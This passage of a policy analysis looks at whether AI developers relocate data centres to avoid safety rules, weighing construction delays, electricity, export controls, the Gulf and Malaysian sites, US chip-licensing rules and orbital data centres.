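The location of training has already affected a copyright case. In June 2025 Getty Images dropped the main training claim in its English lawsuit against Stability AI, a London company, because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. The EU AI Act tries to keep developers from avoiding copyright claims this way. Its preamble says that a developer selling a model in the EU should respect European copyright reservations wherever it trained the model.

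### What decides where a data centre goes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. In their model, a data centre in the United States would be worth about $10 billion to its owner over its life. The table shows their estimates of how much various changes would reduce that value.

| Change at an American site | Loss of value |
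|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on | $172 million |
| A hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

At full capacity the site would earn nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay would cost the owner much less than a year's revenue, because the owner would still earn most of it later and the chips usually arrive near the end of construction.

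The ranking therefore depends mostly on speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the difference comes from the wait for a grid connection, which can last up to seven years in Germany and northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands. Many American developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site for power until the connection is ready.

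Cheap land and labour make little difference, because chips and other computing equipment account for about 80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. Subsidies have to be very large to match the value of opening sooner. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as the site would gain by opening a year earlier.

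Local opposition matters mainly because it delays projects. In the United States, residents worry about electricity bills and about AI taking their jobs. Developers respond to opposition by choosing friendlier states, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues call "jurisdictional arbitrage". Moving may become harder, since legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new sites.

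Export permission cannot be assigned a cost like the other factors, because a site without a required American licence has no advanced American chips to run. The model does not include AI safety rules. It draws on interviews with people in the industry, so the omission is weak evidence that such rules seldom influence the choice of site.

### A one-gigawatt site

A one-gigawatt data centre would draw ten times as much power as the modelled site, or about the output of a nuclear power station. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that an AI data centre of this size cost $50 billion to $60 billion. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American price in the Carnegie model, the electricity to run it at full power for a year would cost about $660 million.

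Published estimates of compliance costs are tiny by comparison. In 2021 the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated that under the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, a company without a quality management system would pay up to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Over twelve years that comes to about €1.2 million, less than 1/30,000 of the site's capital cost. But that estimate was for a high-risk system such as a hiring tool, and a developer of leading models has to do far more testing. A deliberately generous assumption is that safety work takes 200 specialists at $1 million a year each, including the computing time they use, for a total of $200 million a year.

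The next table shows how much a developer would have to save each year to justify choosing a more permissive site that opens later. The savings are the Carnegie losses multiplied by ten and spread over twelve years at an assumed discount rate of 10%.

| Extra delay at the permissive site | Value lost | Annual saving needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.8 billion | $260 million |
| 6 months | $3.5 billion | $520 million |
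| 1 year | $5.4 billion | $800 million |
| 18 months | $8.8 billion | $1,290 million |

Even if the move eliminated all $200 million of safety work, the savings would not make up for a three-month delay. The multiplication is rough, since a gigawatt site is harder to connect to the grid or power with its own turbines. More importantly, the comparison overstates the benefit of relocating, because the developer would still have to run the safety tests if it sold the model in Europe.

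A safety rule could still change where a developer builds if it kept finished chips idle. By the same figures, each month of delay costs a gigawatt site about $600 million. If a regulator took six months to approve a finished site, the delay would cost $3.5 billion, enough to send the developer elsewhere. Approval for each new model would cost less, because the chips could run older models in the meantime. If two sites were otherwise equal, a developer could choose one for even a small saving.

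Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that companies will become more mobile as AI agents do more of their work, because software, unlike employees, can move between data centres. It predicts a race to the bottom wherever companies can choose freely. The argument is stronger for workloads than for buildings. A cloud company with sites in ten countries can shift a job from one to another within hours, so K, the cost of moving in the decision rule used earlier, is close to zero. But the new site must have spare chips, and the saving S is also close to zero unless the rule depends on where the computing happens. Safety rules that depended on location would be as easy to avoid as the swap rules that depended on a parent's guarantee.

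### Gulf campuses with American partners

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain has similar plans with American partners, including Elon Musk's xAI.

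The Gulf offers capital, energy and speed. Officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, whereas an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the region's processes for granting permission to build and connect to the grid as "swift or nonexistent". In their model, before the recent war with Iran, a site in the UAE was worth 3.5% more than an American one, which would be a difference of about $3.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site.

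Lighter AI safety rules are unlikely to have been the motive. When the partners announced the campus, the Trump administration had already revoked its predecessor's safety measures, and California had not yet passed SB 53. The American partners therefore had little safety regulation to escape at home. SB 53 has since come into force, but it has no provisions on where the chips are located.

The United States could attach conditions because exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology, to align its national security rules with American ones, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300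 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. None of these conditions requires anyone to test AI models for dangerous behaviour.

The war has since revealed a cost of building in the Gulf that shipowners do not face when choosing a flag. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their model, a UAE site is 1.7% behind an American one after a short war and 7.8% behind after a long one. For a gigawatt site, 7.8% is nearly $8 billion, far more than the generous safety budget would cost over the same period.

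Electricity also limits how much could move. The six Gulf monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. The Abu Dhabi campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full power, more than 5% of the Gulf total.

### Johor and its Chinese tenants

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, became a data-centre hub partly because Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 to save land and power. Developers found both a few dozen kilometres away in Johor, close enough to serve the same customers without noticeable delay. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that Malaysia's capacity was 100 megawatts in 2023 and would reach about 3,500 by 2027.

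Chinese companies had a further reason to go to Malaysia. Since November 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever that company is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, restated this rule in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese firm therefore could not avoid the rule by importing chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. But it could rent chips that a non-Chinese company owned in Malaysia, and such use of foreign cloud services was still generally lawful in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

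CSIS expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. The arrangement closely fits the definition of regulatory arbitrage, since a Chinese developer got to use American chips without importing any. However, it avoided an export control, and AI safety rules do not seem to have been a motive. China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the Chinese public, so they still apply to a developer with users in China if it trains its models in Johor.

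Smuggling is a separate, illegal practice. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* describes the gap as consistent with smuggling, though trade statistics alone cannot prove it. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or trans-ship advanced American chips. This could help stop servers from leaving the country, but it did not affect customers who used them remotely.

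### The diffusion rule and what replaced it

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited where AI compute could go. It sorted countries into three tiers: the United States and 18 close allies, with almost unrestricted access to chips; about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, with no access; and the rest, with quotas.

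Under the rule, American companies that wanted a general authorisation to build abroad had to keep at least 50% of their AI compute in the United States and at least 75% in the United States and allied countries combined. They could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could therefore put at most 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as Malaysia or the UAE. CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably breach the 7% limit.

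Each middle-tier country also had a quota for other buyers, equivalent to 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips in total through 2027. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, these would need about 70 megawatts, or 2% of the capacity planned in Malaysia. Companies that met strict security standards could get more.

The rule was closer to an AI safety measure than any condition the United States has since placed on chips. It controlled the export of some model weights, required companies with the general authorisation to protect those weights from theft, and made those companies notify the government when they trained a very large model. It also limited relocation regardless of motive, so an American developer could not have moved most of its compute abroad even to a country with stricter safety rules. CSIS warned that the quotas might push middle-tier countries towards Chinese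 technology and towards openly published models, whose weights the rule exempted.

Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, days before its main requirements were due to start, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in an interim rule that also tightened controls on China. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the changes.

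| Period | Chips for American companies in Malaysia | Chinese companies renting chips there |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | No licence needed | Generally allowed |
| Diffusion rule, as written | At most 7% of a company's compute | Limited indirectly by the quotas |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | No limit enforced | Generally allowed |
| Since 19 November 2026 | No licence for qualifying companies, but exporters must report | Supplying data centre needs a licence above a threshold |

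The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, whereas a 100-megawatt site can hold tens of thousands of chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several buildings. Those already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also mention an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a user sees next, which could matter to TikTok's owner.

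The interim rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion. It exempts qualifying companies based in the United States. An American developer moving its compute to Johor would therefore face fewer obstacles than under the diffusion rule, while a Chinese competitor would face more.

### Data centres in orbit

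Some companies want to put data centres in space, where sunlight is plentiful and there are no local residents to object. In November 2025, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, so an orbiting data centre would have something like a ship's flag state. Its operator would have fewer states to choose from than a shipowner does, because only a "launching state" may register the object. But that term includes a state that procures the launch as well as one that carries it out or provides the site, so a small country could in principle offer itself as a registry by ordering launches for foreign companies. Article VI requires states to authorise and continually supervise their private operators in space, but the treaty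 does not define how much supervision is enough, just as the "genuine link" required between a ship and its flag state is undefined.

For now the operator would still depend on governments on the ground, because it needs chips, a rocket, and permission to use radio frequencies and ground stations in the countries it serves. Launching a satellite from Florida also makes the United States a launching state, liable for damage the satellite causes, whichever country registers it.

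### How far chip supply limits arbitrage

AI developers who object to American conditions have almost nowhere else to buy chips, whereas shipowners can choose among dozens of registries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A country therefore cannot attract the largest training runs with light rules alone. It also needs the US government's consent to obtain the chips, and the developer may need separate consent to leave the United States.

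That consent depends on American aims, which have so far been to keep chips from China and sell them to almost everyone else. If a friendly government abolished its AI safety rules, the November rule would not stop an American company from building there, whereas the diffusion rule would have stopped it beyond a certain share. Washington could make safety testing a condition of chip licences, which foreign buyers would find unusually hard to refuse because they have so few alternatives. The condition would not cover the 72% of compute that is already in the United States, where no export licence is needed.

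Smuggling weakens the limit even for its present purpose. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, though its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Better Chinese chips would weaken the limit further, as would ways to train capable models with fewer chips.

The American government can also relax the limit itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) created a way to export some advanced chips to China. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen remote users. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)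 reports that the bureau approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The records mark them "Approved, not shipped".
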